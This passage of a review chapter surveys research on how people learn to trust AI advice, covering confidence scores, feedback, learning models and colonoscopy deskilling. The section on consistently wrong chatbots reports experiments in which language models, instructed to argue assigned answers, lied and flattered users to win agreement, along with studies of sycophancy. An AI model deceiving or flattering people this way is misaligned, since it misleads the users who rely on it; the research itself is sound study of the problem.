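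Before the second session, one group read that the AI performed well, might make some errors and was worth using. The other group read similar information but was also told to stay cautious, use their intuition and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the first group and 0.85 in the second, so telling people to be cautious did not improve their performance.

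Peters and Scharlau also calculated how correct and incorrect advice each changed d′ compared with working alone. Incorrect advice lowered it by 0.68 in the first group and 0.64 in the distrustful one, a difference too small to show that distrust protected people. Correct advice raised it by about 1.5 and 1.4. This difference was more certain, so distrust reduced the benefit of correct advice. When the AI contradicted the answer people had given in the first session, both groups adopted its answer about 74% of the time if it was right and 34–35% of the time if it was wrong.

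The difficulty of the tasks may explain why a warning sometimes helped in Spain but not in Paderborn. In Spain, anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could usually see that the AI was wrong. The Paderborn participants had an average d′ of only 0.95 when working alone, so many could not tell which advice to reject. More caution would have led them to reject some of the good advice too. The comparison group had also read that errors might occur, so the stronger instruction could add less.

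The Paderborn participants reported less trust and more distrust after the accuracy of the advice fell to 60% and below, and neither rating recovered when the accuracy did. But their performance with the advice returned to its earlier level, which suggests they were relying on it about as much as before.

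## Learning how far to believe an AI's stated confidence

A general warning applies to all of an AI's advice, right or wrong, but a confidence score can be more specific because it changes from one answer to the next. Mara, for instance, learned to act on her program's scores of 70%. Many systems are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their scores suggest, or underconfident, meaning they are right more often. People can learn to correct for either, at least when they quickly find out whether each answer was right.

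### Taking the label at face value

People who have had no chance to learn tend to follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. People first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot had solved about a quarter. Participants got no feedback on the correct answers.

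On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label fitted its suggestion: high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the remaining five, the AI was moderately confident. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. People could produce both results by believing high-confidence suggestions and discounting low-confidence ones, which helps when the labels fit and hurts when they don't.

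Fregosi and colleagues also measured conservatism bias, the tendency to keep a wrong answer when the AI offers the right one. They expressed it as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means that people who started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the right one. The ratio was 0.54 when the confidence label fitted the advice and 6.29 when it did not, so a low-confidence label led many people to pass up correct answers. The corresponding ratio for giving up a right answer after wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. It stayed below 1, so people who had solved a puzzle usually kept their answer even when wrong advice was labelled as confident.

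Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of suggestions calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but calibration describes how well confidence scores match results over many answers, not a single one. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate for eight and misleading for seven. Someone who knew this would have ignored the labels, but the participants had no way to find out. The experiment therefore shows how people interpret stated confidence before they have learned anything about a particular system.

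### Fifty trials with feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether experience changes this reading. They recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of four simulated AIs. On each of 50 trials, people watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common, along with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned immediately whether their judgement was correct and earned one cent if it was.

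In fact, every colour had the same number of dots, so looking harder could not help. Always agreeing with the AI could not help either, because the researchers counted its answer as correct on half of the trials. Only the AI's confidence score gave any information about which answer would be counted as correct.

The table shows the typical score for right and wrong answers, calculated from the researchers' settings, and people's accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

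| AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end, when they still accepted 92% of its right ones. They had learned to distrust answers given with 60% confidence, which sounds fairly confident, because those answers were nearly always wrong.

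The standard AI, used as the comparison, was not well calibrated in the usual sense. Its settings imply that it was right about 96% of the time when its score was 60% and about 4% of the time when its score was 40%, so its scores were too close to 50%. Someone who accepted answers only when the score was above 50% would have been right on about 97% of trials. People began at 62% correct, so they did not start with that rule. Much of what this group learned was how strongly the scores indicated whether the AI was right, rather than how to correct a bias in them.

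The standard group's average hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 early on and 2.2 at the end. This rise means that people became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, although they could see no more in the dots than before. In most of the earlier experiments, a rise in d′ meant that people had become better at telling images or texts apart.

### A model of the learning

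Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model that works in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The model assumes that a person converts the AI's score into a belief about its accuracy as follows:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The number b is baseline trust. If it is positive, the person believes an answer with a score of 50% is more likely right than wrong. The number w is sensitivity to the score. If w is 1 and b is 0, the person takes every score literally. If w is 0, the person ignores the scores, and if w is negative, the person treats high confidence as evidence that the answer is wrong.

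After each trial, the person compares the result, counted as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the accuracy they had expected. The difference is the prediction error, and both numbers change in proportion to it:

new b = b + learning rate × error

new w = w + learning rate × error × log-odds of stated confidence

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised in 1972 to explain how animals learn to expect a reward or a shock after a signal.

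Li and Steyvers estimated average starting values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI gives an answer with a score of 90%, a person with these values has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12, which is an 89% belief that the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the error is 0 − 0.89. With a learning rate of 0.18, b then falls by 0.16 to 0.44, and w falls by 0.35 to 0.34.

| Stated confidence | Belief before the mistake | Belief after it |
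|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 28.6% | 42.5% |

After one confident mistake, the person is more doubtful of the AI's other confident answers. They also find its hesitant answers more believable, although they have learned nothing directly about them. This happens because w has fallen, so the person now sees less difference in meaning between high and low confidence scores.

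The rate of 0.18 is only an illustration from the middle of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model. They estimated separate rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the rate for baseline trust was higher after a wrong answer (0.46) than after a right one (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it was higher after a right answer (0.51) than after a wrong one (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the results that best reveal the AI's bias.

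By the last trial, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity to the score reached 2.7 to 2.9 in both groups and in the standard group. Given the settings, a perfect learner would have reached 8. People may still have underestimated how much the scores revealed, or they may have known the rule and sometimes answered carelessly. The model can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats each answer as a random draw based on the person's belief. It correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements.

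### When high confidence means a wrong answer

The reversed AI's confidence scores were as informative as the other AIs' scores, but people had to trust its answers more when its confidence was lower. At first they did worse than chance, accepting 68% of its wrong answers and only 51% of its right ones. By the end they accepted 35% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones.

The average for the reversed AI combines people who learned with people who didn't. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right on more than 60% of the last 20 trials. With the reversed AI, 44% fell short, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the other AIs. If those 44% were guessing by the end, the rest must have been right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as people in the other groups. The division is rough, because someone guessing on all 20 trials would still pass about one time in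 eight.

The people who failed ended with an average sensitivity of 0.01, which means they had stopped using the scores at all. They no longer trusted high scores but had not learned to distrust them, perhaps because it never occurred to them that a higher confidence score could mean the AI was more likely to be wrong.

Li and Steyvers attribute the split between learners and non-learners to different learning rates. After a wrong answer, learners changed their sensitivity to the score at a rate of 0.50, and non-learners at 0.015. But they estimated these rates from much the same answers they used to sort people into the two groups, so the rates describe how slowly some people learned without explaining why.

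### Scores that carry little information

People can learn to correct for confidence scores that are always too high, but experience cannot help them if the scores are the same for right and wrong answers. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, the scores distinguish them no better than chance, and at 100%, they distinguish them perfectly.

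In that earlier experiment, one colour did have the most dots. In each of 100 rounds, the 110 participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, made a final choice and then learned the correct answer. Their own answers were right 55% of the time. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in how informative their scores were.

| AI's accuracy | Informativeness of its scores | People's final accuracy |
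|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

The fifth AI was no more accurate than the people it advised, yet people did as well with it as with the best of the other AIs. They could tell from its confidence scores when to follow it and when to keep their own answer.

By the same measure, the scores in the 2026 experiment were more than 99% informative, although the reversed AI's scores had to be read backwards. Real systems' scores vary widely in how informative they are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which small language models, with three to nine billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A user of such a model could learn to distrust its scores in general, but could not learn from them which answers to check.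 Larger models may do better. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of obtaining a model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions. Asking the model to state a number gave the worst calibration, and signals from inside the model gave the best.

### Distrusting the answers along with the scores

People who learn that an AI is overconfident may conclude that its answers are bad too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the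 overconfident one recognized the bias.

In a second experiment, people read beforehand whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and learned the correct answer after each practice photograph. About three quarters of people with a biased AI now recognized the bias, but their results on the 30 test photographs did not significantly improve. The overconfident AI raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without the extra help, and the underconfident AI raised it by 7.0 points, compared with 6.5. The well-calibrated AI raised it by about 12 points in both experiments.

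People with the overconfident AI seem to have corrected too far. They adopted its advice 70% of the time before the warning and feedback, but only 46% of the time with them, compared with 59% for people with the well-calibrated AI. Both AIs were equally accurate, so an ideal correction would have led both groups to adopt the advice equally often. People also rated the overconfident AI's predictions as less trustworthy, although only its confidence scores were wrong.

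The AI makes only about three mistakes in ten practice photographs, which may be too few for people to learn how large a correction to make. People in the 2026 dots experiment had 50 trials, and they only had to judge the AI, not weigh its answer against their own. The photograph experiment also combined the warning with the feedback, so the word "overconfident" may have caused some of the harm by making the AI sound incompetent.

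### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Many people now use a single assistant for many kinds of work, and it may be much better at some than at others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the assistant, saw the correct answer, and said how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

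People's experience with one task affected what they expected in the next. When a person's belief was 10 points higher at the end of a task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. This could partly reflect temperament, since people who generally trust automation gave higher first estimates in every task. But the assistant's accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next estimate in a calculation that left out people's stated beliefs. Temperament cannot easily explain that result, because the order was random.

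Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. All three tasks involved the same assistant, and a person who knows nothing else about it can reasonably take good answers in one task as weak evidence that it will do well in another. The carry-over did mislead people here, because the assistant's accuracy differed so much between tasks. Someone who had just seen it answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly would start the grammar task expecting too much. They would also tend to leave more of the work to it, since people delegated more when they believed it was accurate.

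### Slow learning or no learning

Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but, on average, only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. The rule gives the correct change in a belief after new evidence, which depends on how firmly the person held the belief. To measure firmness, Biswas and colleagues asked people at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Suppose someone's replies imply a 70% belief, held as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. After one wrong answer, the count would be seven right out of eleven, so the belief should fall to about 64%.

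An average of one half could mean that everybody learns slowly, or that some reports change fully and others not at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalyses the same 240 people's reports to separate these possibilities. After 67% of trials, people gave the same number as before. The reports that changed moved, on average, about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

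This does not prove that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Counting only the reports that changed leaves out small and missing responses, which makes learning look stronger. An unchanged report also does not always mean an unchanged belief, since a person whose belief fell from 70% to 68% may have left the slider at 70. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

Still, some people clearly failed to learn. Those who never changed a report in all 30 trials began about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy, much like everyone else, and stayed there, while the others ended about 21 points away. The people who never changed a report had seen results that were just as surprising, so good first estimates do not explain why they kept them. Measures such as knowledge of AI did not reliably identify the task records that were best described as not changing at all.

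Averages may also mislead in the dots experiment. Its participants gave only yes-or-no judgements, which do not show whether a belief changed a little after every trial or stayed the same for ten trials and then jumped. In the model, beliefs change gradually, but participants who each discovered the rule suddenly, at different times, could produce the same smooth average curve.

### How far the result reaches

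The dots experiment shows that most people can recalibrate within minutes when conditions strongly favour learning. Participants saw immediately after each trial whether the AI was right, and its bias never changed. Without feedback, people in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) did not, on the whole, get better at using an AI's recommendations, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people kept following a chatbot that was always wrong.

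People can also learn the wrong lesson from partial feedback. If Mara learned as Li and Steyvers' model describes, and her only feedback was complaints from real users the program had wrongly flagged, every prediction error would be negative. Her baseline trust in the program's flags would keep falling, however accurate they were.

Late feedback makes it hard to know what to correct. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and judged their choices by the final score. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser or changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. The study was small. A doctor who learns the outcome of a treatment months later faces a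 similar problem.

Researchers have rarely studied how feedback affects people's use of AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies of people working with AI, only ten of which gave participants the correct answers. None compared people who received the answers with people who did not, although some later experiments have.

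The results are most likely to apply to work where answers are quick to check, such as code that can be tested. Even there, people may consider more than the AI's stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AIs answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference.

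People can also keep correcting for an AI's bias after the bias is gone. According to the fitted model, by the end of the dots experiment the average person with the overconfident AI would have given an answer with a score of 60% only about a one-in-three chance of being right. If the developer then replaced that AI with the standard one, about 96% of such answers would be right, but the person would reject most of them until new feedback changed their mind. Li and Steyvers did not test such a switch, or whether people remembered what they had learned the next day.

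## Advice from chatbots that are consistently wrong

Unlike a confidence score, a chatbot can defend a wrong answer, reply to objections and compliment the person who raises them. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with a chatbot that was always wrong. They found that people came to rely less on it only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people often get wrong, and students who tried them beforehand were right only 47% of the time.

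Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It had hidden instructions that specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants read only that the adviser might not always be correct.

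Jones and colleagues used the fifth conversation to measure reliance. However accurate the model had been before, it now argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the model's answer. Some people would have switched anyway after thinking again. The researchers estimated this chance rate as half the difference between a person's confidence and 100%, so someone who was 20% confident would switch 40% of the time, and someone 95% confident would switch 2.5% of the time.

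In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, and the model was right for about half of the participants. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong. Some groups in the third experiment had no conversation and instead received a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many people switched answers.

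| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback after each question | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. Even the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, took place at different times, but the third, which randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, showed the same pattern.

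Feedback helped, but in the first experiment 61% of students still switched to the answer of a model that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with a chance rate of about 40%. On average, these students rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice they said they did not trust. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong reveals the right one, much as the reversed AI's confidence scores did, but few students seem to have worked this out in four conversations.

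### A good record and a wrong answer

In the third experiment, feedback lowered reliance on the unhelpful model by 27 percentage points and raised reliance on the helpful one by 29. When the helpful model was wrong on the fifth question, 67% of the students who had learned of its good record gave up a correct answer, which is overreliance in the strict sense. Feedback had taught them how reliable the model was on average but not how to tell when it was wrong, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call resolution.

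The feedback also gave students reason to doubt their confident answer to the fifth question, because they had answered two of the first four wrongly with high confidence. This may explain part of the rise in reliance on the helpful model. It cannot explain the difference in reliance between the helpful and unhelpful models, because both groups had made the same number of confident mistakes.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, supports this. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer. This rose to 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant increase, but fell to 55% after a mixed record. However, a starting rate of 83% leaves little room for trust to grow. The third experiment suggests that good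 results can also build reliance, at least when people would otherwise have kept their own answer.

People who expect a chatbot to be right may learn more from its errors than from its correct answers. In the experiment with one assistant and three tasks, Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their reported belief when the result was further from what they expected.

### Human advisers

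In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five conversations, their final answer matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. A good record also made more difference for GPT-5 than for human advisers. In the last conversation, people switched to a human adviser's answer 51% of the time if the adviser had been consistently correct, hardly more than the 45% if the adviser had a mixed record.

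This does not mean that people prefer a chatbot to a knowledgeable human. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for an assigned answer, which about half the time was not the one they had chosen. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. A poor explanation like this could keep an adviser from getting credit for being right. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long, and 94% of the people who talked to it guessed that it was an AI.

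In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers still followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often than they followed humans (68% of the time compared with 60%). When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers were 55% accurate, compared with 70% for people who took the quiz alone. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, but it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers.

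Chatbots that can persuade people on factual questions may not influence their other decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people liked a chatbot's advice about charitable donations better than a person's, but gave about the same amount whether a chatbot, a person or nobody advised them. The chatbot and human advisers had recommended almost identical sums, so there was little reason to expect their effects to differ.

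### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues found that the model was only somewhat more persuasive when it argued for a correct answer than for an incorrect one, so people who do not know a bad adviser's record have limited protection against it. In conversations where the model's record could not affect the comparison, people switched to a correct answer 81% of the time and to an incorrect one 71% of the time. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

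Some false answers are hard to argue for. One question was when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it backed down in 54% of conversations. Most of the other false answers were easier to defend, and no model ever backed down on 11 of the 30 questions.

In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with correct answers and 33% with incorrect ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite significant. A more skilful persuader may be able to argue either side convincingly, but the experiment was too small to show that being correct helped human advisers more than it helped GPT-5.

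### Flattery

The researchers had another language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. The AI advisers complimented people's intelligence or reasoning in 33% of their conversations, compared with 3% for human advisers. Flattery was the tactic most clearly associated with people adopting the AI's answer. The odds that they did so were about 1.8 times as high when the AI had flattered them, after controlling for the other tactics.

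The link between flattery and persuasion is only a correlation, since a model may compliment people because they are already starting to agree with it. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues also analysed the model's first message on its own, controlling for what the person had just written, and found a stronger association. But flattery cannot be the main source of the models' influence, because GPT-5 was highly persuasive despite flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

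Experiments suggest that flattery can raise trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated replies about 9% higher in quality when the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told them what they wanted to hear. They also had more confidence in its ability. The conversations were about personal conflicts, where nobody could look up the correct answer afterwards.

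### Agreement as a stand-in for feedback

People who get no feedback can sometimes judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four recorded voices. Half heard a tone after each wrong answer, and the others got no feedback. Both groups came to value the more accurate advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people without feedback give agreement more weight when they are sure of their own answer.

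If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two answers:

chance of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Someone who is right 71% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on 71% of questions, and on 29% of them with an adviser that is always wrong. That difference is large enough to notice. But someone who is right half the time will agree with each adviser on half of the questions, so they can't use agreement to tell the two apart.

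Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that participants couldn't tell the helpful model from the unhelpful one by how often it agreed with them. Each person's first four conversations covered two questions they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong, so both models agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. People who know more about a subject might therefore notice a bad chatbot sooner than these students did. But the result does apply to questions that people have little idea how to answer, which are often the ones they ask a chatbot.

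Agreement is a misleading sign of accuracy when an adviser shares a person's mistakes or tells them what they already believe. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between an adviser who was usually right and one who usually agreed with them. People who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser. Without feedback, some preferred the accurate adviser and others the agreeable one. A chatbot could therefore earn some users' trust just by repeating their opinions.

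Liu and colleagues found signs that people can use their own knowledge to judge a chatbot. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Knowledgeable people are more likely to stay sure in this way, which could explain part of the drop. But the same comparison showed almost no drop with human persuaders, so some quiz takers probably learned to discount what Claude told them.

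### Why conversation is not enough

People can question a chatbot and look for contradictions in its answers, but this may not make up for missing feedback. In the third of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who got no feedback resisted some falsehoods. During the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet in the fifth conversation they relied on the unhelpful model at least as much as on the helpful one. They had rejected particular claims without becoming more wary of the model, perhaps because nobody had confirmed that those claims were wrong.

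The model's explanations were also a poor guide to whether it was right. It used calculations and scientific principles more often when arguing for correct answers, but it also used them for wrong ones. It made false statements in 94% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. Someone who does not know the physics cannot easily check these explanations. Students who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

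Conversation seems to make advice more convincing, whether or not the advice is right. In the third experiment, where all the advice was wrong, 42% of students switched answers after a conversation and 17% after a hint. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a similar problem with chatbots that ask clarifying questions before they answer. People agreed with 52% of incorrect responses after such questions, compared with 39% without them. The questions may have made people think the chatbot had understood the problem. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, part of Claude's advantage over humans was associated with its use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which do not show that it was actually certain.

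### Short conversations with an assigned side

These results may not apply to everyday chatbot use. The comparison between feedback and no feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing for correct answers. The adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback. People with money or their health at stake might check the advice more carefully.

The questions had two options and a definite answer, unlike most requests for career or relationship advice. Jones and colleagues also told the models which side to take and made them disagree with everyone in the last conversation. A normal chatbot's mistakes are unintended, and it gets many things right and may admit uncertainty. Its errors could be easier to spot than deliberate lies, but they could also be harder to spot because there are fewer of them among many good answers.

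Five short conversations in one session are also very different from months of use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which people talked to an assigned AI every other day for three weeks. It measured how they felt about their relationships with other people, but a similar design could test whether users gradually notice that a chatbot is unreliable.

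### Habitual users and health information

People who already use AI heavily may be less careful about its errors. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied "learned dependency", their term for a habit of relying on AI that grows with repeated use and replaces a person's own thinking. In experiments with 338 students and then 563 online workers, they showed participants a hospital's discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o. The AI version was either accurate or contained wrong medical details, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Some participants saw the key passages, including the altered ones, in bold.

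Participants rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale and answered questions about how much they depended on it in general. In the second experiment, people with average dependency trusted the accurate texts about 0.2 points more than the inaccurate ones. The fitted model implies a difference of about 0.66 points for people one point below average in dependency, and slightly more trust in the inaccurate texts for people one point above average. In the first experiment, too, trust followed accuracy less closely in more dependent people.

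Bold type did not change people's overall trust or the link between dependency and poor calibration. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that drawing attention to the important passages is not enough. Their main analysis did not test whether bold type helped the average reader distinguish accurate from inaccurate texts, so a small general benefit is still possible. Other cues, such as a warning that a particular detail is uncertain, might work better than bold type.

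The experiments do not show that using AI causes poor calibration. They did not assign participants to different levels of dependency, and people who trust AI for other reasons may both use it more and check it less. The measures also overlapped. In the first experiment, the questionnaires could not clearly separate dependency from trust, and in the second, the trust scale included general statements such as "I trust AI tools". *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a related pattern in people's behavior. When a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who reported more trust and familiarity were less likely to reach the correct answer.

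The participants in the health experiments had the original instructions in front of them, so they could have found every error by comparing the two texts. But nobody told them afterwards which details were wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether such feedback would have made the most dependent users more careful.

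## Doctors searching for polyps with and without AI

When doctors search the bowel for early signs of cancer, a laboratory examines the growths they remove, but nobody tells them about the ones they overlook. Since about 2019, manufacturers have sold software that marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. A Polish study suggested in 2025 that doctors who use this software find less when it is off. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss after doctors stopped using it.

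### Counting what doctors find

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine. She then draws it back slowly, checking a monitor for polyps, which are growths on the intestine's lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so she removes them with instruments passed through the tube.

A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to research cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some of these never come into view, for instance because a bend in the bowel hides them. Others appear on the screen, but the doctor doesn't recognise them. Software that analyses the video can help only with the second kind.

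The usual measure of a doctor's thoroughness is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend at least 25%, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. But the ADR doesn't show what share of patients with adenomas she identifies, because nobody knows how many patients had one. If 40% of her patients have an adenoma and she finds one in 71% of those patients, her ADR is 28.4%. It would drop to 22.4% if she found adenomas in only 56% of those patients, or if she searched as well as before but only 31.5% of her patients had an adenoma.

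The ADR also rises when a doctor loosens her criterion for removing tissue. If she starts removing every doubtful speck, she will find more adenomas, and the harmless tissue she removes will not lower her ADR.

The software is a neural network trained on images in which specialists outlined the polyps. It draws a box around anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%. Studies of everyday practice have often found smaller benefits or none.

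### Four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors' unaided work changes once they use such software regularly. They examined records from four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the software was active. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction to give doctors time to get used to it.

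The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Correcting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that it cancelled the software's help, or something else, such as a change in the patients, had lowered detection both with and without the software.

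The patients changed during the study because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder, which they could not fully correct for because the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of the unaided cases. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors had begun to hurry.

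The ADR fell unevenly across centres. It went from 39.7% to about 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but only from 21.7% to about 20.9% at another. An unusually high rate tends to come down by itself, because luck usually contributed to it. Without the highest centre, the combined fall would be about 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Removing the most extreme result after seeing the data biases the comparison towards no effect, but the calculation shows how much the combined fall depends on one centre.

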